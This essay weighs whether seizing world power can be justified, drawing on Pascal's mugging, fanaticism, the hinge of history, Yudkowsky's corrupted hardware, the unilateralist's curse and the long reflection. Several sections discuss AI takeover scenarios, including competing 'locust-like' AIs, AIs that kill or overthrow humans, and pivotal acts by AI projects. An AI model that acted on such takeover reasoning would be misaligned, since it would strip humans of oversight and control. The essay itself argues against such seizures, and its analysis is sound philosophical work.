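A seizure of world power differs from Pascal's mugging in what can be lost. Pascal can lose only his wallet, however much the mugger promises him, so a bigger prize always makes the deal look better. A failed or corrupted bid for world power can damage the future itself, so the possible loss grows with the possible gain. A tiny chance of success makes the bid even harder to justify. Suppose that *u* is 0.5 and that the ruler is certain to be good, but that the attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The attempt is then worth making only if failure would destroy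 less than about one part in two million of the future's value, and most wars would destroy more than that.

| Case | *u* | *s* | *b* | *c* | *g* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success, bad ruler leaves nothing of value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| Certain success, bad ruler is as bad as the best is good | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | – | 0.75 |
| Long shot, failure does some harm | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | no value is enough |
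| Long shot, bleak outlook, failure does no harm | 0.05 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Long shot, bleak outlook, failure does some harm | 0.05 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.975 |

When the outlook is middling, even an attempt that cannot fail is worthwhile only if the ruler is more likely than not to be good, assuming a bad ruler would leave nothing of value. If a bad ruler would be as bad as the best future is good, the probability of a good one must exceed 75 per cent. When the outlook is bleak and a failed attempt would do no harm, the ruler need be only slightly more likely than not to be good. But if a failed attempt would destroy a tenth of the best future's value, the ruler must be almost certain to be good. Someone who thinks the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good will require a higher probability still. With *b* at −10, the figure in the second row rises from 0.75 to about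 0.95.

The size of the future does have one alarming effect, which is that it can make a massacre look negligible. The inequality leaves out people who die in the attempt itself, but a billion deaths, compared with a future of 10¹⁶ lives, would add only one ten-millionth to the loss. That is too little to change any row of the table, but it gives no reason to think that a massacre would help. Whether a seizure would help depends on how bad the alternative is and on who would end up ruling, and the history of the communist states is some of the best evidence about who would end up ruling.

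### Replies to the mugger

Philosophers have also looked for general reasons to refuse the mugger, and some of these would defeat the argument for seizing control without requiring an estimate of *g*.

Hanson proposed penalising claims to unique influence. As LessWrong, a discussion forum, summarises it, only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 can decide the fate of that many others who lack similar power. Before seeing any evidence, people should therefore give themselves roughly a one in 3↑↑↑↑3 chance of being that person, which offsets the size of the threat. Someone who hoped to rule 10¹⁶ future people would start with odds of roughly 10¹⁶ to one against having that power. Yudkowsky objected, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, that the penalty might apply even to claims probable enough to take seriously. An American president during the Cuban missile crisis had more influence over humanity's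 survival than almost anyone before him, and he had excellent evidence of it. A penalty large enough to rule out every mugger's claim might also have led him to ignore that evidence.

Another reply is to put a ceiling on value, so that adding more people eventually adds almost nothing. If the whole future could never be worth more than 100 billion lives, Balfour's pint would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life, and Pascal could refuse to hand over his money. A third reply is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Most people do this in daily life, but it is hard to turn into a principle. If a factory's emissions give each of 300 million people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, each person might reasonably ignore the danger, but the factory will kill about 30 of them.

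In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has some such unattractive feature. Suppose you can save one life for certain. You may swap this for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives, then swap again for a chance 1 per cent smaller of saving a hundred, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 1,000 of them you have about a one-in-23,000 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives and will almost certainly save nobody. Beckstead and Thomas call anyone reckless who accepts every swap and also accepts that the last prospect is better than the first. Refusing at some point is timid, because it means giving up a gain, no matter how large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. The only other option is to hold that each prospect is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. This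 means rejecting transitivity, which requires that an option better than a second one also be better than anything the second one beats.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of both vices. The timid person runs out of toilet paper because they stay at home for fear of being hit by a car. The reckless person borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay half the cost of an enormous party up front, hoping to win tomorrow's lottery.

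*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) goes further and argues that recklessness about moral value, which philosophers call fanaticism, is the least bad choice. A fanatic prefers a tiny probability of a large enough good to any guaranteed modest one. People who reject fanaticism must turn down trades that seem attractive, and must either rank structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide. They will often also rank gambles in ways they know they would abandon if they learned more. Wilkinson also objects that if total value has a ceiling, the worth of helping people today depends on how much good the world already contains, and so on how many ancient Egyptians lived happily. He finds fanaticism highly plausible compared with these consequences.

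Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that nobody can consistently reject fanaticism in all cases, but thinks the positive case for it needs more contentious premises. He suggests people who dislike it should leave some of these gambles unranked. The dispute matters to longtermists because, according to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism.

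Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism helps a would-be ruler less than one might expect, because a consistent fanatic must give tiny chances of enormous harm the same weight as tiny chances of enormous benefit. If a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving the future could justify a coup, then a two-in-a-quadrillion chance of ruining it could forbid one. Fanaticism only requires us to make the comparison in the inequality, however small the probabilities.

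Many longtermists reply that the objection doesn't apply to them, because the probabilities they care about are not tiny. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question often put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he stresses that these estimates rest on subjective judgement. One person's share in reducing that risk is tiny. If ten million donors together have a 1 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe, each accounts on average for one chance in a billion, but nobody would call the whole campaign a mugging. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, where one ballot hardly ever decides the result but people still have good reason to turn out.

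This is a reasonable defence of giving money to research on pandemics, but it doesn't do much to justify a seizure of power. A great power or a leading AI company might have a real chance of success, in which case *s* is not tiny and the argument doesn't have to rely on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Its leaders would still have to show that the future would otherwise be poor and that they could be trusted with it.

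### The hinge of history

The argument from enormous stakes also assumes that people alive now can decisively affect the long-run future. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought so, and wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, doubts it. He measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person could do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He takes the hinge claim to mean that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

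Taken at face value, that would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of about ten million. The evidence from a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about three, and the case for a hinge consists mostly of informal arguments.

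People are sometimes right to believe very improbable things. The odds against any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards are about 10⁶⁸ to one, yet we believe the order we see when someone deals them out. But if the cards came out in perfect order by suit and number, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", because another explanation would make it likely. When people conclude that they live at the most important moment in history, the other explanation is that they have reasoned badly.

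His best example is more than 2,000 years old. Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, argued for pre-emption, urging the king to destroy the feudal lords and unify the world before they could form an alliance against him. "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages," he said. Qin did conquer the other Chinese states, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si was not entirely wrong, since later dynasties kept returning to the model of a single empire, but the house of Qin didn't benefit from that.

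MacAskill also argues from the growth of scientific and moral knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 knew too little science, and held too many bad moral views, to do much for the long-run future, and would have done better to pass resources on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, we should do the same for our successors. Money invested at a real return of 5 per cent would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. A longtermist who accepts this should save and teach rather than seize power, because seizing power now would mean acting on moral views that our descendants may find as backward as we find those of Europeans in 1600.

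Mogensen (2022) thinks that neither argument works, in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*. MacAskill calculates his odds on the assumption that humanity will survive and spread among the stars, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because we might not survive. If extinction is possible, one has to average the odds over the possible futures rather than compute them from the average size of the future. Suppose there is an even chance that the future population will be 1 or 1,000. The average is about 500, but a random member's chance of being the most influential person is just over a half, not one in 500. Similarly, if there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least about one in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude better than one in a million trillion.

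Mogensen notes that, on the trend, MacAskill mostly compares earlier people with us and says little about whether each earlier age had more influence than the one before it. The distinction between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as spending, although the two can be hard to tell apart.

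Mogensen's answer to the first argument seems right, and it removes the most dramatic numbers. MacAskill's later estimate of the chance of an early intelligence explosion suggests that he now gives the informal evidence more weight. But Mogensen gets his result by assigning a higher probability to early extinction, so it is a reason to treat extinction as urgent and gives little support to anyone who wants to settle the values of the next billion years. MacAskill's point about fishiness still holds, especially for would-be rulers. They believe that they live at the decisive moment and that they are the right people to decide, and ambition would explain both beliefs.

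### Distant ends and present means

People had argued about sacrificing the present to a vast future good long before anyone estimated how many digital minds might exist. Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, defended revolutionary violence in his essay "Their Morals and Ours" (1938). He argued that only an end can justify a means, but that the end must be justified too, by increasing humanity's power over nature and abolishing the power of one person over another. He denied that this allowed everything, since only means that really led to liberation were permissible. He counted among them the taking of hostages during the Russian civil war, for which he accepted responsibility.

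The American philosopher John Dewey replied the same year. He was not hostile to Trotsky, and had chaired an inquiry that cleared him of the charges made against him at Stalin's show trials. Dewey agreed that an action is justified by its consequences. But he said that anyone who believes this has to examine what each available means would actually bring about. Trotsky had instead deduced from a supposed law of history that class struggle was the way to liberation, so he had never compared it with other means. In terms of the inequality, Dewey wanted Trotsky to estimate *s* and *g* instead of deriving them from a theory.

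Karl Popper added a reason to expect *g* to be low. In "Utopia and Violence", a 1947 lecture, he argued that science cannot settle what the ideal society would be, so people with different blueprints must either persuade or crush one another. Building the ideal takes so long that the next generation may no longer want it, so the builders have to suppress criticism to keep the project on course. Popper recommended that politics fight concrete evils instead. Isaiah Berlin made a related point in "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988). If a perfect and permanent society were possible, any sacrifice for it would be justified, and he thought that Lenin, Trotsky and Mao had believed just that. But Berlin argued that real values such as liberty and equality conflict, so no society could fully realise them all, and people would certainly make the sacrifices without ever reaching the ideal.

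These arguments are strong objections to seizing power to build a particular future, but much weaker objections to preventing extinction. Extinction is a very concrete evil, and people don't have to agree on what future to build in order to prevent it.

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2021) applied the comparison to longtermism in *The Hinge of History*. He wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis used the prospect of a Thousand-Year Reich in the same way. Singer did not suggest that present-day believers in the hinge of history would tolerate atrocities, but he noted that Marx never imagined a regime of terror ruling in his name either. He drew on Phil Torres's Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, where Torres argues that people who believe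 the stakes are so high may be willing to use extraordinary means against anyone in their way. Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now, such as relieving poverty and improving education.

When a forum reposted Singer's essay, one longtermist replied that fighting poverty was extremely unlikely to reduce existential risk as much as work aimed directly at that risk. Others said that a dangerous idea may still be true, and that longtermism belongs as much with movements that widened people's moral concern as with utopian ideologies. They also objected that Singer's argument proves too much, since someone could have warned the young Singer that people might use his concern for the billions of animals on farms to justify genocide. One commenter said that no prominent researcher on existential risk had publicly recommended violence.

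The last reply is the weakest, because Singer's point about Marx was that founders' intentions don't bind their followers. A person's own record isn't much of a guarantee either, as Bertrand Russell showed when he opposed one war and later supported another. The objection that Singer's argument proves too much is better, since almost any cause can seem important enough to kill for. What matters is whether a cause's supporters accept limits on what they may do.

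One commenter suggested a firm rule against committing atrocities, even to prevent worse ones. Longtermists can adopt such a rule, and Bostrom's refusal to treat maxipok as absolute allows it, but they then have to give up always maximising expected value. Balfour's Pascal will not give this up. When the stranger asks whether he is prepared to kill if the expected value calculation favours it, Pascal can only beg him to stop.

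## The case for keeping power divided

Most people who want power to stay divided expect every government, even a good one, to make serious mistakes eventually. They argue that a world with several independent powers can survive those mistakes, while a world with only one may not. They can hold this view without thinking that divided power produces wise decisions.

### Nowhere else to go

Bostrom thinks a singleton is likely and possibly desirable, but he also worries that, while any state can go bad, a singleton that does so takes a whole civilisation with it. Today, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, and some of its people leave. Other states may invade or intervene. Foreign inventions eventually reach it, and reformers can point to more successful countries as a model. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, because it would have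 no independent neighbours.

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin bases his case mainly on the right to leave. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. Someone choosing which country to live in has good reason to study the alternatives, because their choice decides the outcome. Somin favours free trade and largely open borders, and he opposes world government because nobody could emigrate from it.

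Somin also asks how long a good world government would stay good. If a democratic one had a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, the chance of that happening within a century would be 63 per cent. He gives the risk as 37 per cent, which is the chance that democracy would survive.

Outside help greatly affects how long a dictatorship lasts. If an ordinary country has the same 1 per cent risk each year of becoming a dictatorship, and foreign pressure and example then give it a 3 per cent chance each year of becoming free again, it will spend about a quarter of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If nothing could free it, it would eventually become a dictatorship and stay one. A world dictatorship might still fall to a revolt or a coup, but its opponents would have no foreign government to turn to.

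The same arithmetic can be used against a divided world. If rival powers have a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a war that ends civilisation, there is a 63 per cent chance that they will do so within a century, and extinction is irreversible. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on two annual risks that nobody can measure well. Somin himself guesses that if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

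Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside it. Somin accepts that a world government might make it easier to move between regions. Variety and easier movement would restore some competition and give people somewhere to go if their region was badly run. But the centre would decide how much variety to allow, and Somin notes that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, especially in crises. Internal variety therefore protects people much better from a region's mistakes than from the centre's.

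### Decay

Robin Hanson suspects that a world government might get worse even if it began well. In *Will World Government Rot?* he asks why some systems keep improving while others decay. Large software systems usually decay. Programmers add features and adapt the code to new hardware piecemeal, so parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder. Tidying the structure helps for a while, but programmers almost always end up writing a new system from scratch. Legal systems get tangled in a similar way, which is why the emperor Justinian ordered Roman law to be simplified.

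Hanson finds signs of the same process in firms and empires. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with only a few firms innovate much less than those with many, and empires rise and then fall. A group of competitors, however, tends to keep improving. Life as a whole adapts while individual organisms age and die, and an industry can advance while its older firms stagnate. Hanson worries that a world government may be more like a single organism than like life as a whole. Without foreign competitors, its politicians would also be freer to fight over the spoils and suppress dissent.

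The evidence for rot is uneven. Hanson concedes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, and an old firm may grow slowly just because it has already won most of its market. Software and law can become rigid as they grow more complex, but people can also simplify them. Hanson presents rot as an open question and wonders whether a simple, modular world government would avoid it. His worry is separate from Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central office can gather the knowledge scattered through an economy, since even a well-informed government might become too rigid to use what it knew.

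Even if a tyranny that ruled the whole world eventually decayed and collapsed, there might be no other society to rebuild what was lost. When a single empire falls, other societies carry on and can do that rebuilding.

In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries instead that a world government might be competent. He had assumed that any world government created soon probably wouldn't last, because existing forms of government weren't up to running a whole world. He now thinks one might last if it used futarchy, a system he has long promoted in which people vote on goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. The future could then depend on the goals that government started with. If it had an ambitious long-term goal, it might save civilisation from collapse. If it aimed to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it might be very good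 at stopping rivals while a comfortable humanity shrank towards extinction.

So a cure for rot would not make a singleton safe. Better administration would also make it better at pursuing a mistaken goal.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Any goals that people chose today would probably contain moral mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays about AI and the urge to control the future, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2024, in *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*. Carlsmith cited Thomas Jefferson's comparison between holding civilisation to the ideas of its ancestors and making a man wear the coat he wore as a boy.

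Moral uncertainty alone doesn't show that power should be divided. Suppose there are ten moral outlooks, exactly one is right, and nobody can tell which. A controller who picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of getting the whole future right. Ten independent powers, each with a different outlook and a tenth of the resources, are certain to get a tenth of it right. On average the two results are equally good.

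Dividing power works better if the first share of resources matters more than later shares. Carlsmith thinks many people's values are like this, and that space contains enough energy and matter to satisfy nearly all of them. Division also works better if people learn from one another. If three of the nine mistaken powers see that the tenth is doing better and copy it, four-tenths of the future goes right, whereas a single controller who picked the wrong outlook would have nobody to copy.

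The best reply is that a controller could leave the moral questions open. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should implement humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what living people would want if they were idealised, as far as their idealised wishes agreed. The proposal was partly meant to stop people from imposing values on the future that they would reject if they understood more, as the ancient Greeks would have done if they had imposed theirs. Carlsmith's essay "Being nicer than Clippy" discusses the idea.

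This plan leaves room for moral progress, but someone still has to choose how the idealising works. Carlsmith told Patel that he doesn't believe in a ready-made, neutral form of reflection, because different procedures could lead the same person to different values. Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky's plan includes all humans and no AIs, but Carlsmith thinks it should plausibly include AIs that matter morally, if any exist by then. If the designers got either choice wrong, there might be nobody outside the system with the power to correct it.

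### Who could be trusted with everything

In another essay, "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith applies a familiar argument about AI to human beings. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are fragile. An all-powerful AI that had almost all of them but lacked our dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated for ever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends have values that would allow such a future. If small differences in values are disastrous when someone has unlimited power, giving that power to those friends would be as dangerous as giving it to the AI.

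The same argument rules out trusting almost anybody with unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness and the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. The argument even rules out trusting one's future self, whose values may have changed after reading a book or falling in love.

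Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he expects many humans would do much better than a badly designed AI. He thinks most of the danger arises because we imagine one agent with power over everything. People with different values can live together now partly because they never have to find out what the others would do as dictator of the universe. Patel similarly expects the American government to protect him because of its institutions and incentives, whatever its motives. One commenter on the essay noted that ordinary population growth keeps adding people who don't share one's values, but doubted he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion.

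In "When 'yang' goes wrong", Carlsmith uses yang to mean active control and yin to mean receptiveness and letting go. Scott Alexander admitted that perfect central coordination risks producing a Stalin, and Carlsmith thinks Alexander largely accepts that risk in calling for a Gardener. People who set out to plan an economy, design a perfect city or fix a partner have often learned to control less. Believers in a transformed future reply that those projects failed because of ignorance and weakness, which superintelligence could cure. But if everyone could become equally knowledgeable, would-be rulers would differ mainly in what they wanted, and each would trust their own values most.

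A balance of power has to include somebody who cares about people. Carlsmith points out that if power is divided between AIs that want only staples and AIs that want only thumbtacks, there is no dictator, but humans may all be dead. He therefore thinks that whoever holds good values needs enough power to defend them. He also acknowledges that in Bostrom's vulnerable world, avoiding catastrophe might require frightening amounts of control.

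### Aggressors and neighbours

Patel drew on Soviet history to make the case against control to Carlsmith. In his view, Stalin's campaign against the kulaks, the better-off peasants, made no practical sense, since it killed millions and nearly brought down the regime. But the Bolsheviks believed socialism would not survive if it had to compete with kulak capitalism. Patel suspected that some people who say they only want to stop AI from killing everyone similarly distrust where history goes when nobody controls it, and want to take control of it.

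Carlsmith agreed that people often mix up these two aims. Stopping an AI from killing people or violently overthrowing them is self-defence, which almost everyone accepts as a reason to use force. Making sure the future goes well is a far broader aim and justifies much less coercion.

"Being nicer than Clippy" explains the distinction with a thought experiment. Clippy is a nickname for Yudkowsky's standard example of a dangerous AI, one that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a human sect that also loves paperclips but is kind and scrupulously law-abiding. Its members fill only their own garages and backyards with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons.

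The sect's members then work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, and through honest trade and open politics they become more powerful than all other groups combined. They will never hurt anyone, and other people will keep ample space for their own projects, but most of the resources in the reachable universe will become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he regards it as a different kind of wrong from murder or theft, closer to losing a race to settle empty land than to being invaded. People may compete with the sect for influence, but if they attack it, they become the aggressors. He warns that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for force, the more they invite either violence or uniformity.

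The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Liberals don't let parents torture children at home, so they don't treat everything inside a boundary as protected. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete account of when something becomes someone's property or when taxation is fair. Rulers can also describe competitors as aggressors. Stalin accused the kulaks of sabotaging the food supply, which made an attack on them sound like self-defence. Carlsmith told Patel that governments can use real dangers as an excuse to expand their power, and that people have to work out case by case whether the threat is real.

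### Judging one's own case

People who seize power for the common good rely on their own judgement that doing so will help. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that this judgement is untrustworthy. He suggests that some of our ancestors sincerely believed they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, took over, became corrupt themselves and left more descendants as a result. Modern humans may therefore have inherited a tendency to believe sincerely that they would rule better, and then to become corrupt once in power. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

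The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument requires only that feeling justified is poor evidence of being justified. Suppose 1,000 people each have a chance to seize power. Ten of the seizures would help the public, and all ten look beneficial to the people considering them. If ambition makes 30 per cent of the other 990 look beneficial too, 307 people will think they should act, and only about 3 per cent of them will be right. A rule against ever seizing power would then be better for the public, unless a good seizure did about 30 times as much good as a bad one did harm.

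Yudkowsky recommends such a rule: people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit it. He prefers not to say "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe", because people would answer that in their case the benefit was real.

One objection to the rule against cheating to gain power is that only conscientious people will keep it, which leaves power to everyone else. Another is that it favours incumbents, whose judgment is no more trustworthy. The rule forbids only cheating, though, so people can still compete for power openly and band together against a usurper, which partly answers both objections.

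Yudkowsky's exception for machines is harder to defend. He says a well-designed AI need not follow the rule, because corruption by power is a biological adaptation that would not spontaneously appear in its code. But humans would design the AI, choose its goals and decide when to trust it, and some of them would be ambitious. The pivotal acts Yudkowsky later discussed have the same problem, because a small group would have to judge that its own drastic action was justified.

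### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no ambition will act too often if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and their restraint made no difference once one man decided to go ahead. Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

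Suppose that ten groups could each try to seize control, that a seizure would do harm, and that each group independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one group acts is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. For *N* groups, each with a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A group that feels sure it should act may therefore be the one that has made the mistake, although the same arithmetic seemed to favour a pivotal act.

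Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less. Similarly, a group should ask what it would believe if it knew that everyone else had considered the act and decided against it. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. In the seizure example, each of the ten groups would have to cut its chance of error to about 1 per cent to bring the overall risk back to 10 per cent.

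The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced such a choice in 1939, when he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he told nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. triggered Britain's atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. The pre-emption argument depends on estimates like his, and the group with the most alarming estimate of its rivals is the most likely to act.

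The curse can also work in reverse when every member of a group has a veto, because the most pessimistic member then decides and good proposals fail. Bostrom and his co-authors cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A divided world may therefore take too little joint action, as well as suffering from too many reckless acts.

A world with divided power may also contain more groups that are able to attempt a seizure. The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for each group to hold back, but it isn't a reason to want more groups. Defenders of divided power have to rely on the groups' ability to stop one another. If ten groups each have an independent one-in-ten chance of attempting a takeover, and any attempt would succeed, the chance that one of them takes over is 65 per cent. If each attempt has only a one-in-ten chance of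 success, that falls to about 10 per cent, although the failed attempts might do a lot of damage.

### Drift and conquest

Even if nobody seizes control, a divided world might drift towards a terrible outcome. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith supposed that people had learned to make AIs with the values they wanted, and asked whether good values could survive competition with "locust-like" ones, which favour growth and power for their own sake. One commenter guessed that letting locust-like values compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value, and thought that serious safeguards would be needed if attackers had the advantage in space.

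Others are more hopeful about competition. In his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge considers how human values might survive among many competing AIs. A commenter on the forum version read him as suggesting that competition might favour things like friendship, play and democracy. The commenter disagreed, partly because an AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, which then seek still more chips. Humans have never faced competitors that could do this, so history offers only limited reassurance.

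Drift is the most serious problem for Carlsmith's distinction. Locusts who kept the law would count as neighbours, however much of the universe they took over, so stopping them would mean steering the future. Someone confident that the locusts would win has a reason to want at least some central limits on growth.

The other common reply is that today's free countries were largely built by force. Habryka (2026), in *Democracy is worth it*, says he is glad that Europeans colonised North America, despite the atrocities, because it led to the United States and its democracy. He wanted to warn against treating innocence as the highest virtue, a day after warning against accumulating power.

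Many commenters objected. One said that most of the people who might have said it wasn't worth it had been wiped out, along with their families. Another imagined AIs that had replaced most of humanity holding a poll on whether their creation had been good, and argued that even if trillions of them voted yes, that would not have justified replacing us. Others said that westward expansion had little to do with democracy, and that a decent country could have grown up without most of the killing. Habryka agreed that much about the colonisation should have been different, but did not see how the results could have been comparably good unless the United States got to use the land.

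His argument shows that people can live in a good society without having to either approve of how it began or dismantle it. It is a much weaker defence of seizing the whole future, because he starts from a conquest whose results he likes and says little about how often conquests turn out that way. The United States also never controlled the whole world. In the decades before its civil war, thousands of enslaved people escaped from it to freedom in Canada.

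## The case for a limited or shared central authority

Some writers distrust a world ruler as much as the defenders of divided power do, but doubt that rival powers can prevent an arms race or a reckless AI project by themselves. They want a limited central authority, which might have power over only a few dangers, need several parties to agree before it acts, or lose its mandate after a fixed time.

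Preventing catastrophe is the usual reason for wanting such an authority, but MacAskill gave another in a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on the poor a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. None would give anything alone. But a law that took a dollar from everyone would raise a million dollars for the poor, which each person values at $1,000, so all would vote for it. MacAskill doubts that advanced AI would make such laws unnecessary, because each person would still do better by letting the others pay. Some might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the poor and had no reason to contribute. An authority that could bind everyone would solve this problem, and would need little more than the power to tax to do so.

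### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both promoted the long reflection, a plan in which humanity would first reduce existential risk to almost nothing, then work out what is ultimately of value, and only then do anything irreversible on a grand scale, such as spreading to the stars. Ord has suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, in an agenda that MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Quotes about the long reflection*. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that good moral arguments do influence what people believe, but only weakly. The reflection would give such arguments time to take effect before anyone locked in a set of values.

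Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that society can't prevent all other lasting changes while it deliberates. Many small choices add up to changes that are too expensive to undo. Nobody voted to build cities around the car, for instance, but few cities could now pay to reverse it. Hanson argues that changes like this happen every few decades, and that preventing them all for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, amounting to a world government. People would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

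Some commenters in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the article, accepted that the reflection might be dystopian but thought the alternatives worse, especially destruction by AI. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* forecasts an economy run by software copies of human brains, and he replied that he would prefer even an unregulated version of that to a reflection that never ended. Others noted that for most of history people lived in societies that hardly changed, so a static one may suit us better than he supposes. This supports the reflection less than it seems to, because those earlier societies stayed static without anyone having to enforce it.

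A better reply is that the reflection could allow many changes that would be very hard to reverse, and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. The response in the thread was that reversibility depends on how much effort and resources one is willing to use, and that with enough of both, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. But the line doesn't have to be exact. A ban on sending ships to other stars would cover one easily identified act, and cities could go on changing while it was in force. *For A Deep Reflection* defends a modest version like this, because decisions of cosmic significance are worth delaying until AI has improved our ability to make them.

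Even a modest delay may be hard to arrange. One participant in the thread expected AGI within a century or two, before a reflection lasting several centuries could reach any conclusions. Another doubted that people would fund research on Alzheimer's disease and then spend the next thousand years forbidding anything that let them live past 120. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, reducing existential risk also constantly trades off against keeping options open. For example, worldwide surveillance might prevent an engineered plague but also entrench whoever ran the surveillance, so humanity can't just make itself safe first and reflect afterwards. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting material progress could weaken people's capacity for moral progress too, and *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that time to think may not be the main thing humans lack.

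### Viatopia and the lock-in paradox

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future about as good as possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A society that doesn't know its destination can still want wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars, just as lost hikers can climb to higher ground before they know which way to go.

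MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with Popper's advice to fix urgent problems one at a time. He thinks Popper's method gives no way to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to avoid a disaster. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, MacAskill granted that it was mainly a framework for organising thought. But the framework does give a reason not to hand the future to an AI programmed with one person's preferred moral theory.

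It also leads him to want power widely distributed, although he knows many people who worry about extinction want it concentrated. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and would rather see groups with different values bargain with each other. If one group cares about life on Earth and another about filling distant galaxies with happy people, both can get nearly everything they want. His biggest worry about such bargaining is extortion, since people could threaten to do something horrible unless others give in to their demands. Bargaining on that scale would need rules and someone to enforce them.

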